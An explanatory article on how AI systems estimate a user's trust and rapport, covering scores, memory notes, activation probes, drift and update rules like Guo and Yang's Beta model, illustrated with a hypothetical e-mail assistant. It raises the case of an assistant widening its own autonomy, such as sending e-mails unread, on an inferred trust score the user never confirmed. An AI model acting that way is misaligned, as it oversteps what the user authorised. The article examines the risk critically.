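# Estimating a User's Trust: How Inferred Trust and Rapport Drift, and When a System Should Act on Them

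## What an estimate of trust or rapport is, and where systems keep one

A trust estimate is a computer system's inference, updated over time, about how much a particular user trusts it or how good their relationship has become. It is part of a *user model*, which is whatever a system stores or computes about a user in order to adapt to them. A tutoring program's user model, for example, might record which fractions a pupil gets wrong so that the program can pick the next exercise to match. The program's designers can soon tell whether the model is any good by checking it against the pupil's next answers. They would have no such check on a trust estimate, because people seldom say how much they trust a piece of software and are seldom asked. The system may still adjust its behaviour to the estimate, explaining less or asking permission less often as the estimate rises.

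Suppose a consultant named Mara has an AI assistant that drafts and sends e-mails to her clients. The assistant keeps a score for her trust in it, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Mara has approved many drafts but has never said that the assistant may send drafts she hasn't read. If the score reaches 0.9, the assistant's designer has to know what that number measures and whether it justifies doing anything Mara has not agreed to.

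### Trust, reliance and rapport

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people use autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. It defines *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Mara trusts her assistant in this sense if she expects its e-mails to serve her well, although she cannot be certain they will and could lose a client over a bad one. *Reliance* is her behavior, such as approving a draft after skimming the first line.

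Trust and reliance are easy to confuse, partly because other researchers have defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, or even as the risky act itself. Lee and See separate them using a sequence from social psychology. Beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may judge that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also change behaviour without changing trust. Mara might approve twelve drafts in a row because it is eleven at night, and she might rewrite every line to her oldest client because she enjoys writing to him. A count of approvals records reliance, and using it to measure trust requires further argument.

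Practice alone doesn't bring people's reliance on an assistant into line with how often it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had people take advice over a series of conversations from a language model instructed to be always right, right half the time or always wrong. Participants came to rely more on the assistant that was always right than on the one that was always wrong only if they learned the correct answer after each conversation. Mara is probably more like the participants who never learned the answer, since clients rarely write back to say that an e-mail had the wrong tone.

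Trust is also directed at a particular party and task. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) point out in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that a person trusts someone with some task, and may trust someone else with another. Mara may trust the assistant to find the right words but not to decide whether to send an e-mail at all, and a single score between 0 and 1 can't represent the difference. She may also like the drafts but have doubts about the company that hosts her correspondence, and trust in a developer is a separate matter. Some philosophers hold that nobody can really trust software, because trust involves expectations about another's motives and software has none. Manzini and colleagues reply that people often experience the relationship as one of trust even when they know what they are dealing with. This dispute matters less for a trust estimate, because the system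 is estimating the user's attitude, which she can have even if it is misplaced.

*Rapport* is a quality of the relationship between two parties, not of either one alone. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, describe it as a combination of mutual attention, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination, the sense that an exchange runs smoothly. An interaction can have one of these without the others. Teenage boys trading insults can pay close attention to each other without any warmth, and people crossing a busy street can coordinate well while hardly noticing one another. Mara and her assistant have something like rapport when she gives it half a sentence, it writes the e-mail she had in mind, and she answers with a joke.

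Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal propose that the mix of rapport's components changes as a relationship ages. Between strangers, warmth counts heavily and people forgive some awkwardness. Later, they judge the relationship more by how smoothly it runs and no longer feel obliged to be pleasant all the time. If Mara's messages shrink over six months from "Thanks, this is lovely!" to "fine", a program that scores warmth will register a decline, even though the working relationship may be healthy. The proposal concerns pairs of people and draws largely on earlier theories of how relationships develop, so applying it to software is an assumption. The *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale* (2025), a questionnaire for people who have worked with a robot, has two factors instead of the earlier account's three components. Respondents rate eighteen qualities on a five-point scale. Twelve, such as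 warmth and closeness, form the connection factor, and six, such as smooth flow and attentiveness, form the coordination factor. The rapport score is the mean of the two factor averages, so connection and coordination have equal weight however long the parties have known each other.

### Observation, inference and unstated state

The assistant's log contains *observations*, which are records of what Mara said or did, such as approving a draft without editing it at 9.14 on Tuesday. An *inference* is a conclusion that goes beyond the record, such as that she found nothing wrong with the draft, when she may not have read it. Some inferences are about an *unstated state*, an attitude, feeling or wish that she has not expressed, such as being tired of being asked. A trust estimate is nearly always an inference about an unstated state. The exception is just after a *self-report*, in which the user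 states or rates her own trust.

All of this concerns the user's trust in the system. *TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) instead studies whether six language models trust their users, in the sense of acting on claims they cannot check.

### The score, the note and the activations

The simplest kind of estimate is an explicit score that a program updates at each turn. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, designed one for people who work alongside robots. After every task, the program recalculates a score from 0 to 1 using the robot's record of successes and failures. The person rates their trust after each task during a short training session, and afterwards only when they choose to. Guo and Yang call the usual method, a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, a "snapshot", and object that two people can give the same rating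 even though their trust changed in quite different ways beforehand. They also wanted a method that works when people are too busy to fill in forms. Their approach assumes that the person can see how well the robot performs, which is reasonable for a drone that flags threats and then turns out to be right or wrong. But if Mara never hears how an e-mail affected the client, her trust in the assistant is much less closely tied to its record of success.

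An older system did the same for rapport. *Socially-Aware Animated Intelligent Personal Assistant Agent* (Matsuyama, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2016) describes SARA, an animated character that recommended sessions and contacts to people at a conference. A camera and a microphone captured smiles, gaze and tone of voice, a classifier identified moves such as praise or self-disclosure, and a rapport estimator combined these into a continuous score. SARA stored the score in its user model and used it to choose how to talk. It was polite at first, then more personal, and could break a social norm once rapport was high. The estimator was trained on ratings from annotators who watched thirty-second slices of video, shuffled out of order, of students tutoring one another. The score therefore predicted how onlookers would judge a pair of students, and the people at the conference might have described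 their own rapport with SARA quite differently. Consumer products have cruder versions. For example, the companion characters in the chatbot Grok have a "relationship level" that rises with time spent and with doing things the character "likes", according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

The developer can read, log and plot an explicit score, but the user can see it only if the designer displays it.

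An estimate can also be stored in a written memory note. Many assistants, including ChatGPT, save sentences about their users and load them into later conversations. Mara's assistant might have saved "Mara trusts the drafts and prefers not to be bothered with routine ones." Anyone who opens the file can read the note, and if the product gives Mara access, she can see what is wrong with it without any training. But the note has the same form as "Mara's office is in Leeds", so a reader could mistake it for an established fact, whereas a score of 0.6 at least looks like an estimate. The note also doesn't show that the assistant inferred this rather than heard it from Mara, when the assistant wrote it, or how strong the evidence was.

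The remaining place is a language model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that it uses to compute its replies and that change with every word of the conversation. Information about the user can build up in them as a by-product of training, without a designer putting it there. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They gave the models about 58,000 conversations and adversarial prompts, and after each one they asked multiple-choice questions about the user. One question asked whether the user was "skeptical" or "trusting" of AI. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer, averaged over different wordings and orders. They then trained a small add-on to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, so that a second copy of the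 model could reproduce the same answers from those numbers without seeing the conversation.

The compression worked. When Holmov and colleagues also pushed those 128 numbers towards the opposite value, the answer about trust flipped in at least 86 per cent of cases in each of the three models. This is better evidence of an internal user model than a *probe* alone can give. A probe is a small classifier trained to read an attribute from activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that, for some earlier probes on user attributes, the wording of the messages predicted the attributes almost as well as the probes did. That finding neither establishes an internal user model nor rules one out. The 128 numbers still capture the model's picture of the user, and nobody asked the people in those conversations whether they trusted AI.

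Holmov and colleagues trained probes on artificial messages that declared an attribute outright, such as "I don't really trust AI answers". On other messages of this kind, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 for the Llama model, averaged over all thirteen attributes. On natural conversations, where the model had to infer the attribute, they scored 0.43, while guessing would have scored about 0.34. So a tool that detects what users say about their trust may be close to useless for detecting what a model has inferred about it.

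Hardly anyone can read an estimate of this kind, because it takes access to the model's internals. The developer has that access, as does anyone who runs a model with public weights, but Mara does not, and neither does a firm that rents the model over the internet. Even for those with access, the activations are raw numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, presents a tool that puts them into words. One copy of the model describes the activations in English, another rebuilds the activations from the description, and training rewards a close match. The researchers used the tool on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from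 slight and misleading cues, that the user's first language was Russian, and this led the researchers to faulty training data. The tool's descriptions tend to get the theme right but can be false in the details, so a line reading "the user trusts the assistant" would be only a lead to check.

A single product can hold a score, a note and a pattern in the model's activations, and nothing keeps them consistent. If the product's designer resets Mara's score to 0.5, the note still describes her as trusting, and the model will form a new estimate from the next conversation.

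### Drift and real change

*Drift* is a gap that opens over time between the trust estimate and what the user has said, or would say if asked. A change in the estimate isn't necessarily drift, because the user's trust may have changed too. Guo and Yang imagine a household robot that reminds an elderly person of a medical check-up. The person arrives and learns that the doctor has rescheduled and the robot never updated its calendar. Their trust in the robot will most likely fall. The estimate should then fall too, and if it stays the same, it has begun to drift.

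Suppose Mara's score is 0.6 in March and 0.9 in May, after forty approvals. If she would have answered 0.6 in both months, the estimate has drifted by 0.3. If she has meanwhile read her clients' replies, liked what she saw and would now answer 0.9, the score is right. The assistant's log may show the same forty approvals and no complaints in both cases, so the way to find out which is true is to ask Mara, not to collect more of the same data.

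Anyone who builds or judges such an estimate has to choose the evidence first, then the rule that turns evidence into a new value. They then have to consider how the value drifts, what harm follows when a system treats it as fact, and whether the system should act on it, ask the user or leave it unused. The last steps are to test the estimate and to keep a record that the user can see and correct.

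## Choosing the evidence: self-reports, behaviour and the wording of messages

Mara may trust her assistant's wording, its decisions and the company behind it to different degrees. The designer has to decide which of these the score should track before choosing evidence.

### Which trust to estimate

Researchers often divide trust by what the person believes about the system. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* separates beliefs about the system's competence, benevolence (whether it acts for the user's good) and integrity (whether it is honest and keeps to acceptable principles). It also separates cognitive trust, which is based on how reliable the person judges the system to be, from affective trust, an emotional bond.

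A person can trust a chatbot in some ways and not in others. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, followed 27 young adults who used My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, for four weeks in 2024. They answered open questions after one week, midway and at the end. Most found the chatbot useful for small things, and one man was delighted with the carbonara he cooked from its advice. Many wouldn't rely on it for complex or checkable facts, because it gave no sources. Nearly all were unsure what happened to their data, and many limited what they told it.

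One participant, Fredrika, said in the first survey that it was "almost instinct to be polite" to My AI, because it answered much as a person would. In the same survey she said it was pretending to be her friend while trying to figure her out, and she complained about its adverts: "It's shoving in my face that it's all about earning money." A program that scored the tone of her messages might have rated her trust quite high, but her answer to a question about the chatbot's motives would have put it near the bottom.

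Participants' views also changed in different directions. As the weeks passed, some found the chatbot more natural to talk to, while others grew more critical of its accuracy, its lack of transparency or its commercial content. People who treated it as a search tool judged its mistakes more harshly than people who treated it as company, so the same wrong answer could reduce one user's trust more than another's. Landerberg and colleagues recruited through their own networks and collected written answers rather than scores, so the study can't show how common each pattern is. But the existence of these patterns is a problem for any estimate that reduces trust to a single number.

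Suppose Mara would rate her trust at 0.9 for her assistant's wording, 0.3 for its judgement about when to send an e-mail, and 0.5 for the company behind it. The average is 0.57, which doesn't describe her trust in any of the three. If the company then loses some customer data and her trust in it drops to 0.1, the average falls to 0.43. An assistant that responds by explaining its choice of words more carefully would not be addressing the cause of the fall, which is her loss of trust in the company.

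Changing what people rate between two measurements can also look like a change in their trust. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people rated their trust in automation generally before using a chatbot, and their trust in that chatbot afterwards. The mean rose from 3.57 to 3.85, which the paper takes as a sign that the interaction increased trust. It may have, but the two ratings were of different things and the researchers had slightly modified the first questionnaire, so the same people might have rated this chatbot above automation in general from the start. Trust in a particular system and trust in that type of system are related but not interchangeable. Among the 115 participants in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), trust in ChatGPT and trust in language models generally had a rank correlation of 0.587, where 1 would mean that both ratings put people in exactly the same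 order.

The simplest precaution is to write the target down as a question the user could answer. For Mara's assistant, the question might be "How far do you trust me to send routine e-mails to existing clients without showing you first?" The designer can then judge any other evidence by how well it predicts her answer.

### Approvals and interruptions

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect, because the system logs it anyway. There is also a lot of it, which makes it look stronger than it is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but the company says that reviewing them "can become habitual".

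With an approval rate that high, each approval is only weak evidence of trust. Suppose that users who trust the agent approve 99 per cent of requests and users who distrust it approve 95 per cent. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 97 per cent. An approval is then 99/95, or about 1.042, times as likely from a trusting user as from a distrusting one, while a refusal is five times as likely from a distrusting user. One refusal therefore offsets about 39 approvals, because 1.042 raised to the 39th power is roughly five. Mara's forty approvals would together count about as much as one refusal, but only if she made a separate decision each time. The twelve drafts she approved in a row at eleven at night are closer to one observation than to twelve.

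Interruptions can conflict with other behavioural evidence of trust, though they seem like better evidence because the user has to act. In an experiment with people supervising machine partners, *Neural Correlates of Variations in Human Trust in Human-like Machines* defined implicit trust by how often people intervened in the partner's decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. By the experiment's measure, the experienced users trust it less. But they also hand over more work. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

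So two reasonable measures of the same attitude give opposite results. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens and rarely need to stop one. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. I find no reason in the figures to doubt this explanation, but they don't establish that trust rose.

When Anthropic collected these figures, the default setting required users to approve every action, so part of the increase may come from users discovering that they could turn this requirement off. The comparison is also between accounts of different ages. Users who lost trust early and left never reached 750 sessions, and their absence could raise the curve even if nobody's trust had grown.

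The interruptions also have mixed causes. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, which may well reflect doubts about the work. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7 per cent they had already got enough help, in another 7 per cent they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5 per cent they had changed the requirements.

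Continued use is even weaker evidence, because people keep using things they can't easily avoid. The participants in the My AI study used the chatbot for four weeks because researchers had asked them to, and several said they would stop afterwards because they didn't trust it. Mara may use her assistant because her largest client insists on the software it came with. Her behaviour would be more informative if she had a real alternative and something to lose. If the assistant offers to send routine e-mails without her reading them first, and she turns this on for only one client, she has nearly answered the designer's question.

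### Wording and voice

A user's messages contain more detail than a log of clicks, and a language model can read all of them. *VizTrust* (Wang, Tulk Jesso and colleagues, 2025) is a dashboard that estimates a user's trust in a chatbot after every message the user sends. Four copies of a language model, each instructed to act as a social psychologist, rate the user's trust from 1 to 7 on competence, integrity, benevolence and predictability. A fifth copy collects the ratings and a sixth puts them in order. The instructions list cues for trust, such as accepting advice and asking follow-up questions for competence, and sharing feelings for benevolence. The dashboard also plots the length of the messages, their emotional tone and 21 kinds of polite phrasing.

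Scoring the four dimensions separately is an improvement on a single number, but the cues used to score them are harder to defend. In a sample analysis, a user asked how meditation could help with stress. The rater for integrity treated the question as a request for verification, and so as a sign of low trust. The rater for competence could have treated it as a follow-up, and so as a sign of high trust. The user may also have asked only out of curiosity, which would not indicate either.

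Politeness is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with a scenario in which Alex, a software engineer under stress, keeps getting generic suggestions from a therapy chatbot. By the seventh turn, his trust has fallen on all four dimensions, but his messages contain more friendly, polite phrases because he is trying to end the conversation. A program that counted "thanks" as a sign of trust would have raised his score while his trust was falling.

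That scenario is also the only evidence offered for the ratings. Wang and colleagues didn't collect users' own ratings to compare with the tool's, and they left expert evaluation for later. Wang nevertheless says, in Communications of the ACM's *AIs Capture Trust Cues*, that the tool "pinpoints when a conversation turns toward or away from trust". That may be true, but the work so far shows only that language models can produce a plausible chart.

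*Measure and Manage Trust in Human-AI Conversations* (Li, 2023) reports a study by Li, Erickson, Cross and Lee that had a better reference, the participants' own ratings. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 at 12 points while working with a conversational agent that was only sometimes reliable. The researchers then trained statistical models to predict these ratings from the participants' words and the sound of their voices. The most useful features included how positive the wording was and the *formants*, the resonances of the vocal tract that make one vowel sound different from another.

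Two things limit what Mara's designer can take from this. First, the agent asked questions about trust, so the words could contain a fairly direct answer, whereas Mara isn't talking about trust when she dictates a note about an overdue invoice. Holmov and colleagues found that their probes detected declared attributes far better than ones a model had to infer, and the same may be true of trust. Second, formants depend on the speaker's anatomy and on the vowels in the sentence, so a designer who wanted to use them would have to check that the model still works on new speakers talking about other things.

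Researchers can also try to create trust instead of asking about it. In *A Study on the Manifestation of Trust in Speech* (2021), people put factual questions to a voice assistant after hearing that earlier users had rated it highly or poorly. The assistant then reinforced that impression by answering all or only some of the questions correctly. This gives good reason to expect different levels of trust. But repeated wrong answers are also annoying, so a model trained on such recordings might learn to detect annoyance rather than distrust.

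Some cues that an observer could easily take for rapport may even accompany lower trust. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) studied 42 people who played a resource allocation game with an AI and a human teammate whom the researchers had trained to express high, neutral or low trust. Less trust went with more mirroring of another's words, which the paper interprets as a response to uncertainty.

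### Whose judgement of rapport?

Estimators of rapport tend to come with impressive scores, and what a score means depends on who supplied the right answers. The usual measure is the *concordance correlation* (CCC), which is 1 when predictions match the reference values in pattern, average and spread:

CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of predictions + variance of reference values + squared difference between their means)

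If the reference values are 2, 3 and 4 and a program predicts 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary correlation is 1. Both variances and the covariance are 2/3, and the means differ by 1, so the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) is 1.33 ÷ 2.33, or 0.57. The CCC is lower because every prediction is one point above its reference value. It measures agreement with the reference values, not whether those values were right.

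*The 2026 ACII Dyadic Conversations (DaiKon) Workshop & Challenge* (Tzirakis, Baird and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that uses 945 video conversations between pairs of people. One task is to predict how rapport changes during a conversation. Because trained human raters are expensive, the organisers used a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to produce the reference labels. The model scored rapport from 0 to 1 in overlapping 30-second windows, using the transcript and tags, such as "joy" or "monotone", that another program had derived from the voices. The organisers then smoothed the scores over time.

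Their best simple system, which used only audio, reached a CCC of 0.68. Video alone reached 0.26, and the two together 0.59. Tzirakis and colleagues suggest that their way of averaging the video lost important detail. Another possible reason is that Qwen produced the labels without the video. Audio carries the kind of information the labels were based on, whereas a smile that nobody mentioned couldn't have affected them. The 0.68 measures how well one program reproduces another's labels, which did not include any judgements from the people in the conversations.

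A system's estimates can be compared with ratings from human observers who watched the people concerned. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI*, Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) put a small robot near the entrance of a Japanese drugstore, where a hidden operator spoke through it to customers. They kept 62 sessions with 97 people, and the median encounter lasted 40 seconds. Three observers watched the videos and rated each customer's apparent rapport with the robot from 1 to 5, using a shortened version of the Connection-Coordination Rapport Scale. The researchers then gave three language models the same instructions and compared their ratings with the observers' average.

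| Estimator | Input | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Transcript | 0.477 |
| GPT-5.4 | Transcript | 0.555 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript | 0.580 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript, audio | 0.550 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Transcript, audio, video | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (transcript), averaged with separate audio and video models | Transcript, audio, video | 0.656 |

This is a good result for language models that had no training on these recordings, although each ran only once and 97 people are too few to settle which is best. The combined system was off by 0.47 points on average, compared with 0.90 for random guesses drawn from the other scores. Given only the transcript, Gemini matched the observers better on connection (0.614) than on coordination (0.473). That would matter for Mara, because Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal expect coordination to become more important the longer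 a relationship lasts.

The observers agreed well with one another, but they could all misjudge how a customer felt. They gave low ratings to people who ignored the robot or walked off while it was speaking, though some of those people may have liked the robot and been in a hurry. Sakuramoto and colleagues state that they estimated rapport as third parties judged it, not as the customers felt it, and they warn against basing decisions about individuals solely on such estimates.

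How much this matters depends on how closely observers and participants agree. In *Rapport with Virtual Agents*, Cerekovic, Aran and Gatica-Perez (2017) collected both kinds of rating from conversations between people and two animated characters. *Detecting Low Rapport During Natural Interactions in Small Groups from Non-Verbal Behaviour* (Müller, Huang and Bulling, 2018) reports that this study found the two ratings only weakly correlated and the participants' own harder to predict. It also describes earlier work by Bernieri and colleagues, in which observers went mainly by how expressive people were, while the participants' ratings varied with the situation.

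An estimator that matches observers' ratings well can still be a poor guide to customers' feelings if the ratings themselves reflect those feelings poorly. The combined system in the drugstore had an ordinary correlation of 0.717 with the observers. Suppose the observers' ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with what customers would have said. If the system's estimates are related to the customers' feelings only through what the observers also noticed, their correlation with those feelings is about 0.717 × 0.3, or 0.22. Without that assumption, the correlation could be anywhere from −0.45 to 0.88, and only asking the customers would narrow the range.

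Designers can train a system on people's own reports of how they feel. Müller and colleagues recorded 78 people in 22 group discussions and asked everyone to rate their rapport with each of the others. A program that analysed faces then tried to identify the quarter of participants who had evoked the least rapport. Its average precision was 0.7, compared with 0.25 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. But the target was the average feeling of two or three other people towards someone, and a designer who wants to estimate one user's attitude to one assistant needs that user's answers. The system also has to take each person's habits into account when interpreting faces, since some participants smiled almost constantly and others hardly at all.

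### When the user's own answer misleads

Self-reports also have weaknesses, most obviously that there are so few of them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) measured trust at a single point in time, and notes that most studies of technology acceptance do the same. A program can score a conversation every 15 seconds, as in DaiKon, or about 240 times an hour, but Mara would switch off an assistant that asked about her trust even once an hour.

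The answer also depends on how the question is worded. *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary study of people who turned to chatbots for emotional support, asked them how much they had trusted the chatbot "during this chat". Someone could truthfully answer "completely" after a comforting conversation and still say that they don't trust chatbots much. If Mara's assistant stores only the number, a later reader can't tell which question she was answering, so the assistant should also store the question's wording and the date.

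People may also give higher ratings out of kindness. In the group discussions that Müller and colleagues recorded, participants gave one another an average of 5.41 out of 7 for rapport, 5.81 for liking and 5.22 for competence, but only 3.71 for leadership and 4.14 for dominance. The researchers suspect that people avoided low ratings where these might hurt. Users may be kind to software too, even though it has no obvious feelings to hurt. Fredrika was polite to My AI without meaning to be, and Mara might overstate her trust if the assistant itself asks about it in its usual friendly voice. A plain form on a settings page is probably a safer place to ask.

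Cerekovic and colleagues found that extraverted and agreeable people reported more rapport with both animated characters in their study. These people may have felt more rapport, or they may tend to give higher ratings. Either way, it is safer to compare Mara's answer with her own earlier answers than with another user's.

These are reasons to ask well and to treat Mara's answer as approximate. They don't justify replacing it with an observer's rating or a model's reading of her messages, because the score is supposed to represent her attitude and only she can report it. Behaviour and wording can still help during long stretches when she hasn't been asked. If she answered 0.6 in March and has approved forty drafts since, the designer has to decide how far to let those approvals, which are recent but weak evidence, move a score based on a stronger but ageing answer.

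## Choosing the rule that updates the estimate

An *update rule* combines the old estimate with new evidence to produce a new one. Most published rules come from research on robots and automated driving, where a person may watch a machine succeed or fail a hundred times in an hour. A designer who borrows one for an assistant that writes e-mails needs to know the assumptions behind it.

### How trust changes with experience

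Guo and Yang built their rule to reproduce three patterns from earlier experiments. A person's trust depends strongly on what it was a moment before. Failures usually change it more than successes do. Trust also becomes more stable with experience, so a first failure tends to do more damage than one after many tasks.

Failures usually affect trust more than successes do, but the difference varies between people. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise simulated robots that searched for survivors, and report each rise or fall in their trust. They fitted one equation to the periods when the robots did well and another to the periods when they did badly, then grouped people by how long earlier trust persisted in each equation. By that measure, 33 per cent lost trust faster than they gained it, 8 per cent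 gained it faster than they lost it, and 59 per cent were about even. These groupings are somewhat rough. In the equation for the largest group, poor performance still had nearly three times the weight of good performance, and the 8 per cent amounts to about four people. Even so, a designer who uses the same ratio of failure to success for every user will probably be wrong about some of them.

Trust can also recover very slowly. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on it. For one group, the AI behaved normally for ten questions, gave five wrong answers with high confidence, and then went back to normal. This group bet 5 cents on average, against 7 cents for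 a group that saw no such errors. When the researchers varied the number of errors, people who had seen five still bet only 5.3 cents over the last 20 questions, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. Confident errors in mathematics also lowered bets on trivia, by about half as much as they lowered bets on mathematics.

A bet shows how far someone felt able to use the AI's stated confidence. It isn't quite a measure of trust, since someone who is sure the AI is wrong can also bet 10 cents. The study's predictions of the bets are at least as useful to a designer. A program that used only the AI's current confidence was off by 2.9 cents on average, and the same type of program with a summary of the person's history was off by 2.0. The most important item in that history was the person's average bet so far, well ahead of their record of right and wrong judgements.

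### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's Beta model stores two numbers, alpha and beta. They work like weighted counts of successes and failures, with a starting amount for the attitude the person brings to the first task. The estimate is

estimate = alpha ÷ (alpha + beta)

After a success, the program adds a fixed weight, w_s, to alpha. After a failure, it adds another weight, w_f, to beta. Suppose Mara starts at alpha 6 and beta 4, with w_s = 1 and w_f = 2.

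| Record so far | Alpha | Beta | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 1 success | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |
| 20 successes | 26 | 4 | 0.87 |
| 20 successes, 2 failures | 26 | 8 | 0.76 |

The regularities follow from the arithmetic. Where D is alpha + beta, a success raises the estimate by w_s × beta ÷ (D × (D + w_s)), and a failure lowers it by w_f × alpha ÷ (D × (D + w_f)). At the start, a success adds 0.04 and a failure subtracts 0.10. After 22 e-mails, D has grown from 10 to 34, so a success adds less than 0.01 and a failure subtracts 0.04. Mara's assistant would then need seven successes to make up for one failure. With these weights, however, a success has the larger effect when the estimate is below about 0.35, because it has more room to rise than to fall.

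The estimate also settles over time. If a share r of all e-mails succeeds, then after n e-mails alpha has grown by about r × n × w_s and beta by about (1 − r) × n × w_f. For large n the starting values hardly matter, and the estimate approaches r × w_s ÷ (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f). If ten e-mails in eleven succeed and w_f is twice w_s, the estimate approaches 10 ÷ 12, or about 0.83.

The rule's two starting values and two weights are unknown for each person. Guo and Yang first fit them to earlier users who reported their trust after every task. For a new user, the program looks for the four values that make her reports so far most probable, while favouring values that were common among the earlier users. It repeats this search only when she gives a new report. The report changes the weights and starting values that the program uses to calculate the estimate, but doesn't replace the estimate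 itself.

Between reports, twenty successes and two failures give an estimate of 0.76, whether Mara has studied every client's reply or been on holiday all month. The program can learn only from her reports that she is unusually forgiving or that she started out sceptical.

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people. Each person had controlled four simulated drones while checking their pictures for threats, with help from an automatic detector that was sometimes wrong, and had rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model a person's first ten ratings and every tenth one after that, and had it predict the rest. The other 38 people served as the earlier users.

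The model's *root mean square error*, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. A time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992 had an error of 0.101, and OPTIMo, a probabilistic model that Xu and Dudek published in 2015, had an error of 0.139. To make the three comparable, Guo and Yang removed the inputs describing the person's behaviour, which OPTIMo normally uses, so 0.139 is the error of a reduced version. They didn't include the simplest alternative, which is to repeat the person's last rating until the next one arrives.

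The error rose with the *report gap*, the number of trials between one rating and the next, from 0.059 with a gap of 2 to 0.064 with 5, 0.072 with 10 and 0.085 with 25. Collecting more ratings at the start helped less. With a gap of 10 afterwards, starting with 40 ratings instead of 10 reduced the error only from 0.072 to 0.068. So about 28 ratings spread over the session gave a lower error than about 46 collected mostly at the beginning, although the two errors cover different stretches of the session. This is a reason for Mara's assistant to ask one question now and then instead of a long list in the first week.

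The model also fits some people poorly, which the average doesn't show. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators" because their ratings rose and fell in ways the drones' record didn't explain. Another group, the "disbelievers", reported low trust throughout, and four participants almost always gave very low ratings however well the drones did. An assistant with a good record would keep raising its estimate of such a person's trust between reports.

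Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant and that each task ends in an immediate success or failure. Few of Mara's e-mails fit these assumptions. A client may take two weeks to answer, or may like the content but be annoyed by the greeting. An update to the language model may also change how well the assistant writes.

In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) replaced the single verdict with a continuous score for a robot arm's movements, and updated alpha and beta 20 times during each task. They also gave older evidence less weight. Their version was more accurate than the original in three of five test runs and less accurate in the other two. The only participant was a 25-year-old man with technical experience of working with robots, so the study shows little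 more than that the calculation works.

Their paper does identify a problem with how Beta models represent uncertainty. Alpha and beta define a curve that shows how plausible each level of trust is, from 0 to 1. The curve gets narrower with every update. Mara's curve has a standard deviation of 0.15 at the start and 0.07 after 22 e-mails, although she hasn't reported anything in between. If the assistant split each e-mail into ten parts and counted every part as a success or failure, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.02, and the estimate would appear much more certain without any new information about Mara.

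### Inferring trust from what a person does

Another approach is to treat trust as hidden and infer it from behaviour. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, did this for a robot arm that cleared a table of three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could move the object themselves or let the robot continue. The team gained three points if the robot moved the glass safely and lost nine if it broke the glass, but lost no points if it dropped a bottle.

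Their *linear Gaussian* model predicts trust after each event as

new trust = a × old trust + b + random variation

where the random variation follows a bell curve, and a and b differ by event. Suppose that, on their scale from 1 to 7, a success has a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, and a failure has a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. A success then raises trust from 4 to 4.3, but only from 6 to 6.1. A failure lowers it from 6 to 5, but only from 3 to 2.6. These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches what Chen and colleagues found: people with more trust lost more after a failure and gained less after a success.

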